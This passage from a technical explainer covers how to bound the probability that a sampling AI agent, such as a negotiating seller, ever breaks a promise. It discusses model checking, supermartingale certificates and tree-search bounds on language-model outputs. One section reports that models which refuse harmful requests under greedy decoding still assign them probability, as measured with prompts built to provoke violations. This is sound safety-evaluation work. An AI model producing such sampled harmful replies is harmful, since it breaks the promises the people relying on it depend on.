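The chance of no violation in H fresh draws is at most (1 - c)<sup>H</sup>, which tends to zero as H grows. A violation is therefore certain in an endless interaction, though it may take a very long time. If the seller's four logits always lie between -10 and 10, c is 5.2 × 10<sup>-10</sup> at temperature 1, and a violation becomes more likely than not within 1.3 billion offers. The result does not apply to a seller that shuts down after one sale.

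Researchers first worked out this mathematics for language models when asking whether a model that writes one token at a time will ever stop. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, prove that a text ends with probability 1 if the end-of-text token has probability at least f(t) at each step t, whatever came before, and the sum of all the f(t) is infinite. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) gives the same statement and proof in textbook form. Du and colleagues also show that transformer language models always stop eventually. The proof of the general condition doesn't rely on anything special about the end-of-text token, so it also applies to a forbidden offer in a negotiation that never closes.

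The condition also shows what an everlasting promise would take. The risks have to shrink from step to step so fast that their sum is finite, which makes them a summable schedule. Du and colleagues give two small networks, each with a choice between writing a letter and stopping, that fall on either side of the line:

- In one network the chance of stopping at step t is 1/(e<sup>t</sup> + 1), counting from t = 0. The sum is finite, and the network stops at some point with probability of only about 0.702.
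- In the other, the chance is 1/(t + 1), counting from t = 1. The chance of having continued through n steps is (1/2)(2/3)(3/4)···, which comes to 1/(n + 1) and tends to zero, so the network is certain to stop.

In the second network, the gap between the two logits is ln t, which shows that even a margin that grows without limit can fail if it grows too slowly.

A schedule that would work for the seller is to allow offer t a risk of 6ε/(π²t²), because these risks add up to exactly ε over an infinite number of offers. The margin required at offer t is then

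$$m_t=T\ln\frac{\pi^2|F|\,t^2}{6\varepsilon}.$$

For a total risk of 1% at temperature 1, the required margin is 5.1 at the first offer, 14.3 at the hundredth and 32.7 at the millionth. A network with bounded logits eventually can't reach it. The operator could instead keep the margin fixed and lower the temperature slightly with every offer, but the seller would then drift towards greedy decoding and lose the intended benefits of sampling. A promise that covers only a stated number of offers is much easier to keep.

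### Do errors always compound?

Yann LeCun used the same algebra in a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*) to argue that language models must fail at long outputs. If each new token has an independent chance e of taking the model outside the set of reasonable answers, the chance of still being inside after n tokens is (1 - e)<sup>n</sup>, which falls exponentially with n. With e at 1%, the odds of failure are even after about 70 tokens. LeCun called independence "a very strong assumption". Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the formula but points out that it also requires a constant error rate and errors that the model can never repair.

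The assumption that errors cannot be repaired matters most. Miranda proposes comparing the formula with a two-state Markov chain, in which a model that goes off track can recover. Suppose the chance of going off track is 1% per token and the chance of recovering is 20%. In the long run, the model is on track 95% of the time. Without repair, the chance of still being on track after 1,000 tokens is 0.004%. If a task is judged only by its final answer, the exponential argument fails when the model has even a modest ability to recover.

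Models can recover from errors, but not reliably. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) inserted errors into models' reasoning and found some self-correction in every model tested. The errors still hurt every model except R1, a reasoning model, and hurt small models most. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that most models correct errors presented as someone else's more readily than the same errors in their own output. Adding the word "Wait" after the error often prompted a correction, so the models had the ability to correct these errors but weren't using it.

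Errors can also make later errors more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models keep a running total of numbers looked up in a list, and planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns. The more wrong totals the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models that reason at length before they answer largely avoided the effect. Du, Yang and Welleck (2025), in *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference*, use a simple model of text generation in which a bad token raises the risk of another and a good token lowers it again, though never below its starting value, e. The risk stays at e until the first bad token, so the chance of generating n tokens without a bad one is still (1 - e)<sup>n</sup>, even though the errors are far from independent.

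If the buyer can accept an offer of 80 as soon as the seller makes it, better offers afterwards can't undo the sale. The exponential argument therefore holds for the seller, even if the steps aren't independent. The upper limit δ on the risk per step gives the product bound, and the lower limit c, which comes from bounded logits, makes a violation eventually certain. Promises about where an agent ends up, such as a robot's promise to return to its dock, are different because the agent can recover from a bad step, and a certificate for the whole interaction can take that recovery into account.

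An operator can give the agent time to withdraw mistaken offers by making offers binding only after a short delay. If the agent withdraws at least 90% of its mistaken offers in time, whatever the history, the risk of a binding 80 falls to a tenth of δ. The risk still compounds, but the chance of at least one binding 80 reaches 50% after about 9,000 offers instead of 900.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object to the exponential argument on other grounds. They suggest that only 5% to 10% of tokens are decisive and that the error rate on the rest approaches zero as context builds up. They conclude that if the number of decisive tokens stops growing, reliability no longer depends on length. Their argument combines findings from other work, and nobody had measured all its quantities together on one benchmark. It also needs a stronger assumption than they state,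 because an error is still eventually certain if the error rate at token t falls only as fast as 1/(t + 1). A version of the idea can still help the seller. If an engineer proves that a violation is possible only at the few tokens that state a price, the horizon needs to count only those tokens.

### The half-life of an agent

The debate about compounding moved from tokens to whole tasks when METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, published data on how often agents complete tasks that take humans different amounts of time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, observed that a constant risk of failure for each minute a human would need fits the data fairly well. Each agent then has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling the length squares the chance of success. The simplest explanation would be that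 a long task is a chain of subtasks, all of which must succeed, and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes.

If the risk is constant, the task length for 80% success should be about a third of the length for 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which reports METR's data, found a ratio between a quarter and a sixth. In February 2026, Ord withdrew the half-life hypothesis, which assumes a constant risk, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted a Weibull distribution, which lets the risk rise or fall over time, and for every model the fitted risk fell as the task went on. Ord added that two curves that fit the data about equally well differ by a factor of 20 in the task length at which an agent reaches 99% success. The curves give hardly any guidance at the much higher reliability that commitments need.

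The risk may only appear to fall. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that if tasks differ in difficulty, the same curve can appear even when the risk within each task is constant or rising. For example, suppose the agent with 100 states starts in a random state and stays there. Across many such agents, the average risk at the first decision is about 10<sup>-4</sup>. Among those that have no violation after 500 decisions, it is about 1.7 × 10<sup>-6</sup>, because most of the agents in the bad state have already had a violation, though each agent's own risk is unchanged. A long record without violations is evidence that the agent has been in a good state, but it gives little assurance if a counterpart can move the agent to the bad one.

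Zhao then used repeated runs of the same tasks to separate differences between tasks from changes within them. In METR's data, Zhao found no evidence that the risk fell during a task, and for several of the strongest models it seemed to rise. This interpretation assumes that the opening steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short task. Zhao tested the assumption with chains of simple arithmetic, in which the 24-step version was the first half of the 48-step version. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. In a further experiment, the failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% when the task ended at step 24 and 13.4% when it continued to step 48. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop between 48 and 96 steps,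 and the lists accounted for about half of it.

These were arithmetic errors, but a seller's risk of breaking a promise could also rise as a longer catalogue or contract lengthens its prompt. A risk measured in short negotiations may be too low for the same round of a long one, so δ has to cover the risk on the inputs that long negotiations produce.

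## Can a whole interaction be verified instead of one step at a time?

The product bound uses the worst-case risk at every step, even if the agent rarely reaches the state where that risk arises. An engineer who models how the state changes between steps can account for how rarely the agent reaches that state.

A different seller can't jump straight to a forbidden price. It has a concession level between 0 and 6, which rises by one each round with probability 0.1 and otherwise falls by one, or stays put if it is already 0. Level 6 is forbidden because the seller then offers less than 85. The risk of a breach in the next round is 0.1 at level 5 and zero at every lower level, so the smallest valid per-step bound is 0.1, and the product bound passes 50% after seven rounds. But a seller that starts at level 0 has to climb six levels, with only a 0.1 chance of rising in each round. Its actual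 chance of a breach within 1,000 rounds is only about 0.0013.

### Working backwards through a Markov chain

The figure of 0.0013 comes from a Markov chain, a model of states and the probabilities of moving between them, in which the next state depends only on the current one. Write $r_k(s)$ for the chance of reaching a forbidden state within $k$ steps from state $s$. It is 1 if $s$ is forbidden. For any other state it is 0 when $k=0$, and otherwise

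$$r_k(s)=\sum_{s'}P(s,s')\,r_{k-1}(s'),$$

where $P(s,s')$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$.

With one round left, the risk is 0.1 at level 5 and zero at lower levels. With two rounds left, the risk at level 4 is 0.01. With three left, the risk at level 5 grows to 0.109, because the seller may fall to level 4 and climb back. The risk at level 0 is zero with five or fewer rounds left, one in a million with six, and 0.0013 with 1,000.

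Probabilistic model checkers such as PRISM and Storm automate this. Users write their questions in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), a formal language for statements about the probability of events over time. The statement "the probability of a breach within 20 rounds is at most 1%" becomes $P_{\le 0.01}(\Diamond_{\le 20}\,\text{breach})$, where the diamond means "eventually". PCTL also has an "until" operator, which can express the chance that every offer is permitted until the deal closes.

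To check a neural policy, an engineer has to combine it with a model of its environment. Gross and Spieker start from the initial state, compute the network's action probabilities, and add every state that an action with positive probability can lead to. They repeat this for each new state until none are left. The probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ is the sum, over all actions, of the probability that the policy picks the action times the probability that the action leads to $s'$. In one of their examples, the policy picks "up" in state A with probability 0.3, and "up" leads to state B with probability 0.2, so the probability of moving from A to B is 0.06.

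The method was tested on three small games. In Freeway, a chicken crosses a busy road, and in Avoidance, an agent shares a grid with two moving obstacles. The third game is a simplified version of Crazy Climber, in which sampling actions raised the collision probability from 0 to 1.

| Game and event | States, greedy | States, sampled | Probability, sampled | Time, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
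| Freeway: gets across | 123 | 496 | 0.7 | 11 seconds |
| Freeway: turns back to the start | 21 | 272 | 1.0 | 6 seconds |
| Crazy Climber: ever collides | 8,192 | 40,960 | 1.0 | 22 minutes |
| Avoidance: collides in under 100 steps | 625 | 15,625 | 0.84 | 22 minutes |

The size of the network has little effect on how hard the verification is, because the method uses only the network's outputs. A larger network takes longer to evaluate, but it adds no states to the chain. In the MILP approach, each neuron can add a binary variable to the problem. The Crazy Climber policy had 1,024 neurons per layer, and the other two policies had 64.

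The number of states matters much more, and sampling increases it. Softmax gives every action a positive probability, so the chain has to include the consequences of even the least likely ones. In all three games, the sampled policy could reach as many states as Gross and Spieker found when they checked the environment without a policy. Each moving object also multiplies the count. Avoidance has 15,625 states because there are 25<sup>3</sup> ways to place three objects on a grid of 25 cells. On such a grid, a third obstacle would bring the total to about 390,000.

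### Policies with memory

Gross and Spieker require a memoryless policy, one that chooses its action from the current state alone. An engineer can meet this requirement by including in the state any history the policy uses. If a seller's policy uses only the buyer's last bid (one of 100 values), its own last offer (one of 4) and the round number, twenty rounds give at most 8,000 states. But if it uses the whole conversation, the 400 possible combinations of bid and offer in each round produce about 10<sup>52</sup> possible histories after twenty rounds.

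A recurrent network compresses the history into a hidden state, a list of numbers it updates at each step. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews earlier attempts to turn these hidden states into a finite set and finds that the computation required grows exponentially with the length of the list. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) adds that a verifier that covers the hidden states with simple shapes will usually include some that no real history could produce, so it may report breaches that can't happen.

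### Grouping states into cells

A car's speed and its distance from the car in front can take any value in a range, so an exact chain would have infinitely many states. Bacci and Parker group these states into cells, which are regions bounded by flat faces. As in the single-step analysis, they split each cell into pieces and compute lower and upper bounds on each action's probability within each piece. For each piece and action, they compute a new cell that contains every state the action could lead to. They repeat the process on the new cells until they reach the horizon.

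The result is an interval Markov decision process (IMDP), which leaves choices open and gives each transition a range of probabilities. Here the open choice is which piece of the cell contains the real state. The solver runs the same backward recursion as before, but at each step it picks the piece and the probabilities that make failure most likely. Suppose one action has a probability between 0.6 and 0.9 and leads to a cell with a risk of 0.01, while the other has a probability between 0.1 and 0.4 and leads to a cell with a risk of 0.2. In the worst case, the first action has probability 0.6 and the second has probability 0.4, so the risk is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.086.

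Bacci and Parker's main theorem is that the risk computed this way is an upper bound on the true risk from every state in the starting cell. The proof is by induction on the number of steps left. The real state lies in one of the pieces, and the real action probabilities lie within that piece's ranges. The solver takes the worst case over all the pieces and all the probabilities in their ranges, so the risk it computes is at least as high as the true risk.

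The printed proof instead sets every probability to the top of its range at once. This generally isn't allowed, because the tops usually add up to more than 1. The theorem is still correct because the argument works with the real probabilities.

Bacci and Parker tested the method on policies with two hidden layers, of 32 units for a bouncing ball and 64 for the car and an inverted pendulum. With a three-hour limit on each run, they could typically check horizons of up to 20 steps for the ball, 7 for the car and 6 for the pendulum. Building the model took most of the time. The bound for the pendulum policy, which chooses among three actions, was 0.057.

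The car experiments varied three settings. Cells could be rectangles, octagons or more general shapes fitted to the policy. The allowed spread of an action's probability within a piece was 0.33 or 0.5. The program could also merge cells to save time, replacing a new cell with an earlier one that entirely contained it.

| Cell shape | Allowed spread | Bound without merging | Bound with merging |
|---|---|---|---|
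| Octagon | 0.33 | 0.031 (152 min) | 0.078 (60 min) |
| General | 0.33 | 0.038 (113 min) | 0.47 (70 min) |
| Rectangle | 0.33 | 0.040 (176 min) | 0.084 (85 min) |
| Octagon | 0.5 | 0.12 (52 min) | 0.12 (30 min) |
| General | 0.5 | 0.16 (48 min) | 0.53 (34 min) |
| Rectangle | 0.5 | 0.17 (64 min) | 0.62 (29 min) |

All twelve bounds apply to the same 7-step problem, so the true worst-case risk is at most the lowest of them, 0.031. The bound of 0.62 therefore overstates the risk by at least 0.59. This excess, called slack, comes from the method and not from the policy. For the bouncing ball with its larger range of starting states, merged rectangles gave a bound of 0.63 and octagons gave 0.0, so practically all of the 0.63 was slack.

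### Why the slack grows with the horizon

The true risk of a breach grows with the horizon, but so does the slack, and the final figure doesn't show how much each contributes. Suppose an engineer groups the concession seller's levels 0 to 2 into one cell and levels 3 to 5 into another. Whenever the seller is in the lower cell, the solver has to allow for it being at level 2, from which it crosses into the upper cell with probability 0.1. This is true even after the seller falls to level 1, because level 1 is in the same cell. The solver likewise has to allow for level 5 whenever the seller is in the upper cell. Two rises are therefore enough for a breach in the model, even if they aren't consecutive.

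| Rounds, from level 0 | True risk | Bound with two cells |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 8.1% |
| 20 | 0.0019% | 61% |

Using a cell for each level would remove the slack completely, but larger problems may need too many cells. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022) note in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* that the number of cells has to grow with the horizon because the error accumulates at every step. Marzari and colleagues also call scalability the main bottleneck for multi-step verification, which has no standard benchmarks.

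Slack also arises when a verifier bounds each transition separately. For example, one state in a cell might move left with probability 0.9 and another might move right with probability 0.9. The cell's two upper limits then add up to 1.8, although the probabilities for any one state add up to at most 1. *Formal Verification of Stochastic Systems with ReLU Neural Network Controllers* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reduces this error for robots whose motion is subject to random noise. If two destination cells are far enough apart that no state is likely to reach both, the method bounds the chance of reaching either by the larger of the two limits plus a small allowance. In the example, this would lower the bound from 1.8 to slightly more than 0.9.

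*Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri and Soudjani, 2026) builds interval models from observed transitions when the system's equations are unknown. The models are factored, meaning they use the separate variables that make up a state to store the model more compactly. In tests that included a pendulum and a four-dimensional robot, the proved probability of success was up to 25 percentage points higher than with a leading unfactored method, and the program needed up to 23 times less memory. The proved probabilities are confidence bounds, because the observed transitions are a random sample.

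### Supermartingale certificates

Another approach avoids following the process step by step. The engineer looks for a function V that gives each state a danger score, with three properties:

- V is never negative.
- V is at least 1 in every forbidden state.
- From every permitted state, the expected value of V after one step is at most its current value plus a constant c, which is zero or positive.

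If such a function exists, then

$$P(\text{violation within }H)\;\le\;V(\text{start})+cH.$$

The proof adds a shrinking allowance to the score, giving $M_t=V(s_t)+c(H-t)$ after t steps. In each step, V rises by at most c on average and the allowance falls by exactly c, so M doesn't rise on average. This makes M a supermartingale. A classical inequality, which Žikelić and colleagues also use, says that a non-negative supermartingale ever reaches a value λ with probability at most $M_0/\lambda$. A breach within the horizon would bring M to at least 1, so the probability of a breach is at most M's starting value, V(start) + cH.

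For the concession seller, let $V(i)=9^{i-6}$ at level i, so that V is 1 at level 6 and nine times smaller with each level down. At levels 1 to 5, the expected next score is

$$0.1\times 9V(i)+0.9\times\frac{V(i)}{9}=V(i).$$

The score therefore doesn't change on average. But at level 0 the seller can't fall any further, so the expected score is 1.8 times the current one. The increase is 0.8 × 9<sup>-6</sup>, or 1.5 × 10<sup>-6</sup>, which is the value of c. Over 1,000 rounds from level 0, the bound is 0.0000019 + 1,000 × 0.0000015, or about 0.0015. The exact risk is 0.0013, and the product bound is practically 1.

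V is a certificate because anyone can check it without knowing how the engineer found it. The check covers each state once, however long the horizon is. To bound the risk over 20 rounds, a buyer only has to change H, which gives a bound of 3.2 × 10<sup>-5</sup>.

If the interaction ends by itself, c can be zero and the bound holds without a time limit. Suppose the seller starts at level 1 and the deal closes as soon as the level returns to 0. Level 0 then no longer has to satisfy the third condition, so the chance of a breach is at most V(1) = 9<sup>-5</sup>, or about 1.7 × 10<sup>-5</sup>, however long the negotiation lasts.

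### Training a network to find the certificate

For most systems nobody can guess a suitable V. In *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales*, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to find one. Their certificates prove that a system reaches a target region with probability 1. Outside the target, V must fall by at least a fixed amount ε per step on average, so the expected time to reach the target is at most V(start)/ε. If the concession seller's target is level 0 or level 6, the level itself can serve as V, with an ε of 0.8. From level 5, the seller therefore reaches one of them in at most 6.25 rounds on average. The exact average is about 5.4. For systems that move a limited distance in each step, Lechner and colleagues also prove that the chance of a long delay falls exponentially with its length. In this example,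 the chance of taking 100 rounds or more is at most 0.02%.

Their program alternates between a learner, which trains a candidate V, and a verifier, which checks it and returns any states where it fails as new training examples. The verifier can't check infinitely many states, so it checks a grid of them and requires a slightly larger fall at each grid point. The extra margin covers the states in between, because limits on how steeply the policy, the system and V can change also limit how much the condition can change between grid points. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables. A grid with 100 points per variable has 10,000 points for two variables and 10<sup>12</sup> for six. Both of their test systems had two variables.

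In the 2022 paper, the group extended the method to reach-avoid guarantees, which state that a system reaches a target without first entering an unsafe region. To prove that this happens with probability at least p, V must be at most 1 at the start and at least 1/(1 - p) in unsafe states, and it must fall on average until the system reaches the target. For a probability of 0.9, V must be at least ten times as high in an unsafe state as at the start. The seller that closes at level 0 meets these conditions with a slightly flatter function, $8^{i-6}$ divided by its value at level 1, which falls by almost 9% per round on average. The seller therefore closes a deal without a breach with probability at least 0.99997.

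For neural policies, the proved probabilities were much lower. Žikelić and colleagues proved 93.3% on a two-dimensional system, 92.1% on a noisy inverted pendulum and 90.4% on a collision-avoidance task. Adding a safety threshold to the earlier certificates only after training gave 83.4% on the first task and 47.9% on the second, and failed on the third. In another experiment, they couldn't certify any of three poorly trained policies without changing them. When the program could also adjust the policy, it proved 96.7% for the two-dimensional system and 80.9% for collision avoidance, but still failed on the pendulum.

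In both papers the policy is deterministic, and the randomness comes from outside the policy. Extending the condition to a policy that samples its actions seems straightforward, because the expected value of V becomes a sum over actions, each weighted by its softmax probability. But the verifier would need sound bounds on those probabilities throughout the state space.

Later work makes certificates easier to obtain and reuse. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) notes that when certification fails, developers often have to retrain the controller and try again without clear guidance on what to improve. Its method trains controllers and neural certificates for systems that change continuously in time. If the certificate is at least β in the unsafe region, the system reaches its goal safely with probability at least 1 - 1/β, so a β of 1,000 would give a probability of at least 99.9%.

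*VeRecycle* (2025) recovers guarantees from an old certificate when a system changes after certification. A simple version works for the concession seller. If an update changes what happens at level 5 in some unknown way, the engineer can treat level 5 as forbidden too, and multiply the old certificate by 9 so that it equals 1 there. The bound for 1,000 rounds rises from 0.15% to 1.4%, but it holds whatever the update did at level 5.

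Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) found in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* that reinforcement learning can produce a certificate as a by-product. A policy's value function gives the expected total reward from each state, with later rewards counting for less. If the agent earns a reward of 1 at every step it spends in the goal region, the value rises on average as the agent approaches the goal, so the difference between the maximum possible value and the current value falls. Under suitable conditions this difference is a valid certificate, even for a policy that samples. They confirmed their results on a small grid world with PRISM. But the method proves only properties that hold with probability 1. It could show that a negotiation eventually closes, but not that a softmax seller never offers 80, because softmax gives every available offer some probability.

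### What each method assumes about the buyer

The product bound holds whatever the buyer does, as long as the network's input stays in the domain covered by the proof. Calculations that track the state from step to step also require a description of how it changes, and in a negotiation much of that change depends on the buyer.

| Method | What it would assume about a buyer |
|---|---|
| Gross and Spieker | Replies with known, fixed probabilities |
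| Bacci and Parker | Gives one known reply in each situation |
| Sun and colleagues | Responds by a linear rule, plus bell-curve noise |
| Lechner and colleagues; Žikelić and colleagues | Follows a known rule, plus noise from a known distribution |
| Nazeri and Soudjani | Keeps behaving as in the recorded data |
| Abate and colleagues | Replies with fixed probabilities |

These assumptions are reasonable for a pendulum but not for a buyer who gains from a breach. Even in the car example, the vehicle in front drives at a constant 28 metres per second, so the bound of 0.031 does not apply if that vehicle brakes. Marzari and colleagues warn that strategic opponents change both what a guarantee means and how hard it is to compute.

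An engineer can drop the assumption of fixed behaviour by specifying the buyer's possible moves and requiring the certificate's conditions to hold for each one. Suppose the buyer can choose, in each round, any probability between 0.05 and 0.2 that the seller's concession level rises. The function $V(i)=4^{i-6}$ satisfies the conditions for every such choice, with c at most 0.00015. The risk over 1,000 rounds is therefore at most 15%, even if the buyer plans ahead and remembers every earlier round, because the conditions hold after every history. The actual worst-case risk is about 10%, which occurs when the buyer always chooses 0.2.

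*Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) automates a similar search for systems with unknown parameters. It treats the parameters as part of the state, so that one certificate covers every value in a range. In the "demonic" version, the guarantee must also hold for every strategy that chooses actions based on the current state. An engineer could build the seller's fixed policy into the system and treat the buyer's moves as the actions. However, the algorithms require systems described by polynomials, which rules out softmax networks, and the experiments used only random walks.

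No certificate can make up for a buyer with too much influence. If the buyer could raise the probability of a concession to 0.5, the level would no longer tend to fall, and a seller starting at level 0 would breach its promise after 42 rounds on average.

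## What can be proved about a language model that writes its offers?

The seller in the example picks one of four prices with a single draw. A seller built on a language model writes its offer in tokens, and each token is a separate draw from a softmax distribution over tens of thousands of options. The forbidden set F is now the set of all strings that offer a price below 85, whatever their wording.

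Verifiers that bound logits over a whole region of inputs don't scale to language models. The image transformers in the 2026 competition had about 70,000 parameters, while language models have billions. Researchers therefore fix one prompt, run the network as it is and study the distribution of its replies.

### The tree of continuations

The possible replies to a prompt form a tree. The root is the prompt, each branch adds one token, and each node is the text so far. A node's probability is the product of the token probabilities along the path from the root to it. One forward pass (one run of the network) gives the probabilities of all the children of a node.

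Suppose the prompt ends with "My offer is" and a partial search has found the following.

| Reply | Probability | Status |
|---|---|---|
| "100", then stop | 0.900 | permitted |
| "110", then stop | 0.050 | permitted |
| "80", then stop | 0.006 | forbidden |
| "800", then stop | 0.001 | permitted |
| Begins "100, less" | 0.020 | unexplored |
| Everything else | 0.023 | unexplored |

The probability of an offer below 85 is at least 0.6%, because the search has found that much. It is at most 4.9%, because the unexplored 4.3% could all turn out to be forbidden. With q for the explored forbidden probability and u for the unexplored probability,

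$$q\;\le\;P(\text{forbidden})\;\le\;q+u.$$

Both limits are sound whatever the order of the search, provided that every reply ends or the operator cuts it off at a fixed length. Searching further narrows the gap between them. If the search finds that a quarter of the probability in the "100, less" branch goes to "100, less 20" and half goes to "100, less 10", the limits become 1.1% and 3.9%.

A list of forbidden tokens would not have the same effect, because the token "80" is harmless when a "0" follows it, and "100" can begin a forbidden offer.

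The upper bound cannot be lower than the unexplored probability. To prove a bound of 0.00077 for this one prompt, an engineer would have to explore outputs that together account for at least 99.923% of the probability. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion combinations for the first two tokens alone.

### Keeping only the likeliest tokens

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) introduces LLMChecker, which keeps the tree small. At each node, the tool adds tokens, most probable first, until their total probability reaches a threshold α or there are k of them. The remaining probability goes to a "rest" state, where the process ends. A scoring function labels each text, for example by counting gendered words, and a model checker computes the probability of reaching a text with a given label.

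The approach depends on a few tokens carrying most of the probability. Across 153 prompts, the three most likely tokens carried more than 90% of the probability on average in Google's Gemma models, while it took more tokens to reach that share in Llama 2. Given the opening words of the novel *Lolita*, Gemma-7B had a 33% probability of closely matching the original over the next five tokens, compared with 6% for the smaller Gemma-2B. After "The player won because", Mistral-7B's next five tokens had a 3.65% probability of leaning towards male terms and a 0.30% probability of leaning towards female terms. Calculating the male-term probability produced about 255,000 states and took 13 hours.

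These figures are exact for the reduced tree but are lower bounds for the language model. The gender calculations used an α of 0.8, and 0.8<sup>5</sup> is 0.33, so the tree may have left out two thirds of the probability or more. Llama 2 may therefore still produce female terms, even though their reported probability was 0.0000. In a two-token test on Gemma-2B, raising k from 9 to 32,000 increased the probability of male terms from 0.004 to 0.005 and the number of states from 499 to 9,637.

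*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that a search keeping at least a share α of the probability at every step keeps at least α<sup>L</sup> after L tokens. This holds only if the cap of k tokens never stops a step before it reaches α. Keeping 99% per token guarantees only 37% of the probability after 100 tokens. Guaranteeing 99.923% over 100 tokens would require keeping 99.99923% at each.

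The share actually kept can be much higher, since a model that is nearly certain of every token loses almost nothing. But a consistent top choice doesn't show that the rest of the distribution is harmless. Kapoor and colleagues built such trees for 100 harmful requests. Four models refused every request under greedy decoding, yet the trees contained harmful replies with a probability of 0.4% for two Qwen2.5 models and 21% for Mistral-7B.

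### A planning model with no visible mistakes

Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, keep account of the probability that a reduced tree leaves out. In their method, a token with a probability below 0.5% gets no node of its own. Its probability goes to a "low-probability" end state, as does any path whose total probability falls below 0.01%. Two further end states collect outputs that break the basic format and outputs still unfinished after 20 tokens. All other paths end in a complete output. Write $P_D$ for probabilities in this reduced chain and $P_M$ for those of the model. For any property φ of complete outputs, their soundness theorem is

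$$P_D(\varphi)\le P_M(\varphi)\le P_D(\varphi)+P_D(\text{low})+P_D(\text{invalid})+P_D(\text{unfinished}).$$

The proof is the same as for the seller's tree. Every path in the chain is a real path with its original probability, and in the worst case every path that left the tree would have had the property. The "invalid" term can be dropped if no continuation can repair a broken format.

Spieker and colleagues tested a small GPT-2 model with a vocabulary of 53 tokens. The model reads six features of a part, such as its geometry and surface finish, and writes a sequence of manufacturing operations. They tested eight versions, trained on between 1% and 70% of the 7,840 possible parts. They checked whether each sequence followed the conventional order of one shaping operation, then any operations that remove material, then any finishing operations.

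| Parts used for training | Accuracy on test parts | Average low-probability share | Test parts with a proved 90% chance of correct order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47.8% | 86.3% | 0% |
| 10% | 99.7% | 15.5% | 25.2% |
| 15% | 100% | 9.3% | 57.6% |
| 30% | 100% | 5.1% | 97.1% |
| 70% | 100% | 2.6% | 100% |

In the best version, no explored path broke the ordering rule. But 2.6% of the probability was unexplored, so the certified upper limit on the chance of a misordered plan is about 2.6%. That limit is an average over the test parts, and a promise has to hold for the worst one. The last column gives a limit that covers the worst part, because a proved 90% chance of correct order for every test part means that none has more than a 10% chance of a misordered plan.

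Spieker and colleagues also refine the tree in rounds. In each round, they rank the discarded branches by probability, open the top five and run the model checker again. Across 50 parts, five rounds lowered the median unexplored probability from 2.7% to 2.1% for the best version, and from 92.9% to 91.9% for the one with the least training. Lowering the token threshold from 0.5% to 0.01% still left 1.9% unexplored. They call this remainder irreducible and describe it as spread over many valid alternatives, but they didn't open those branches to confirm that the alternatives are valid.

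Even a partly explored tree is useful for finding faults. A shortest-path algorithm can find the most probable forbidden output if the length of each branch is the negative logarithm of its probability. For one part, the version trained on 1% of the data had a 0.35% chance of writing a particular plan that began with grinding, a finishing operation, and greedy decoding would never have produced that plan.

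The second test used a GPT-2 model with 87 million parameters and a vocabulary of about 2,700 tokens, which writes molecules in a text notation called SMILES. The chemistry program RDKit checked whether each finished string described a possible molecule. The chains had 13,150 states on average, compared with 18 for the best planning model, and each took about nine minutes to build and check. The search found at least one valid molecule on 90 of the 200 prompts. For those prompts, complete strings had an average total probability of 24.8% and valid ones 8.4%, so about two thirds of the probability of complete strings was on invalid ones. The true average chance of a valid molecule could be anywhere from 8.4% to 83.6%, because the search left about three quarters of the probability unexplored.

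### Exploring the likeliest text first

In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) choose the search order more carefully. Their program always takes the most probable unresolved text. It classifies the text if it is a complete reply and otherwise opens it with one forward pass. It stops when no unresolved text has a probability above a chosen tolerance. They prove that no method that opens one text per pass can reach this point in fewer passes. A text is never more probable than its beginning, so every method has to open all the incomplete texts above the tolerance, and this one opens no others.

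They tested BEAVER on five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using prompts with instructions designed to provoke violations. The program can show that a prompt is acceptable as well as that it is risky. For toxic language from Qwen3-4B, it proved that the probability of a violation was at most 10% for 142 of 300 prompts and above 10% for 54, and left 104 undecided. A limit of 10% is about 130 times the seller's 0.00077, and lower limits quickly become expensive. The same model gave these averages on prompts that invited it to write insecure code, with replies of up to 32 tokens:

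| Tolerance | Forward passes per prompt | Unresolved probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>-2</sup> | 219 | 39% |
| 10<sup>-3</sup> | 1,161 | 25% |
| 10<sup>-4</sup> | 6,126 | 15% |

Each tenfold cut in the tolerance took about 5.3 times as many passes and removed less than 40% of the unresolved probability. If both trends continued, reaching 0.077% would take hundreds of billions of passes for a single prompt. The extrapolation is crude, but it suggests faster hardware alone won't make small bounds practical for free text.

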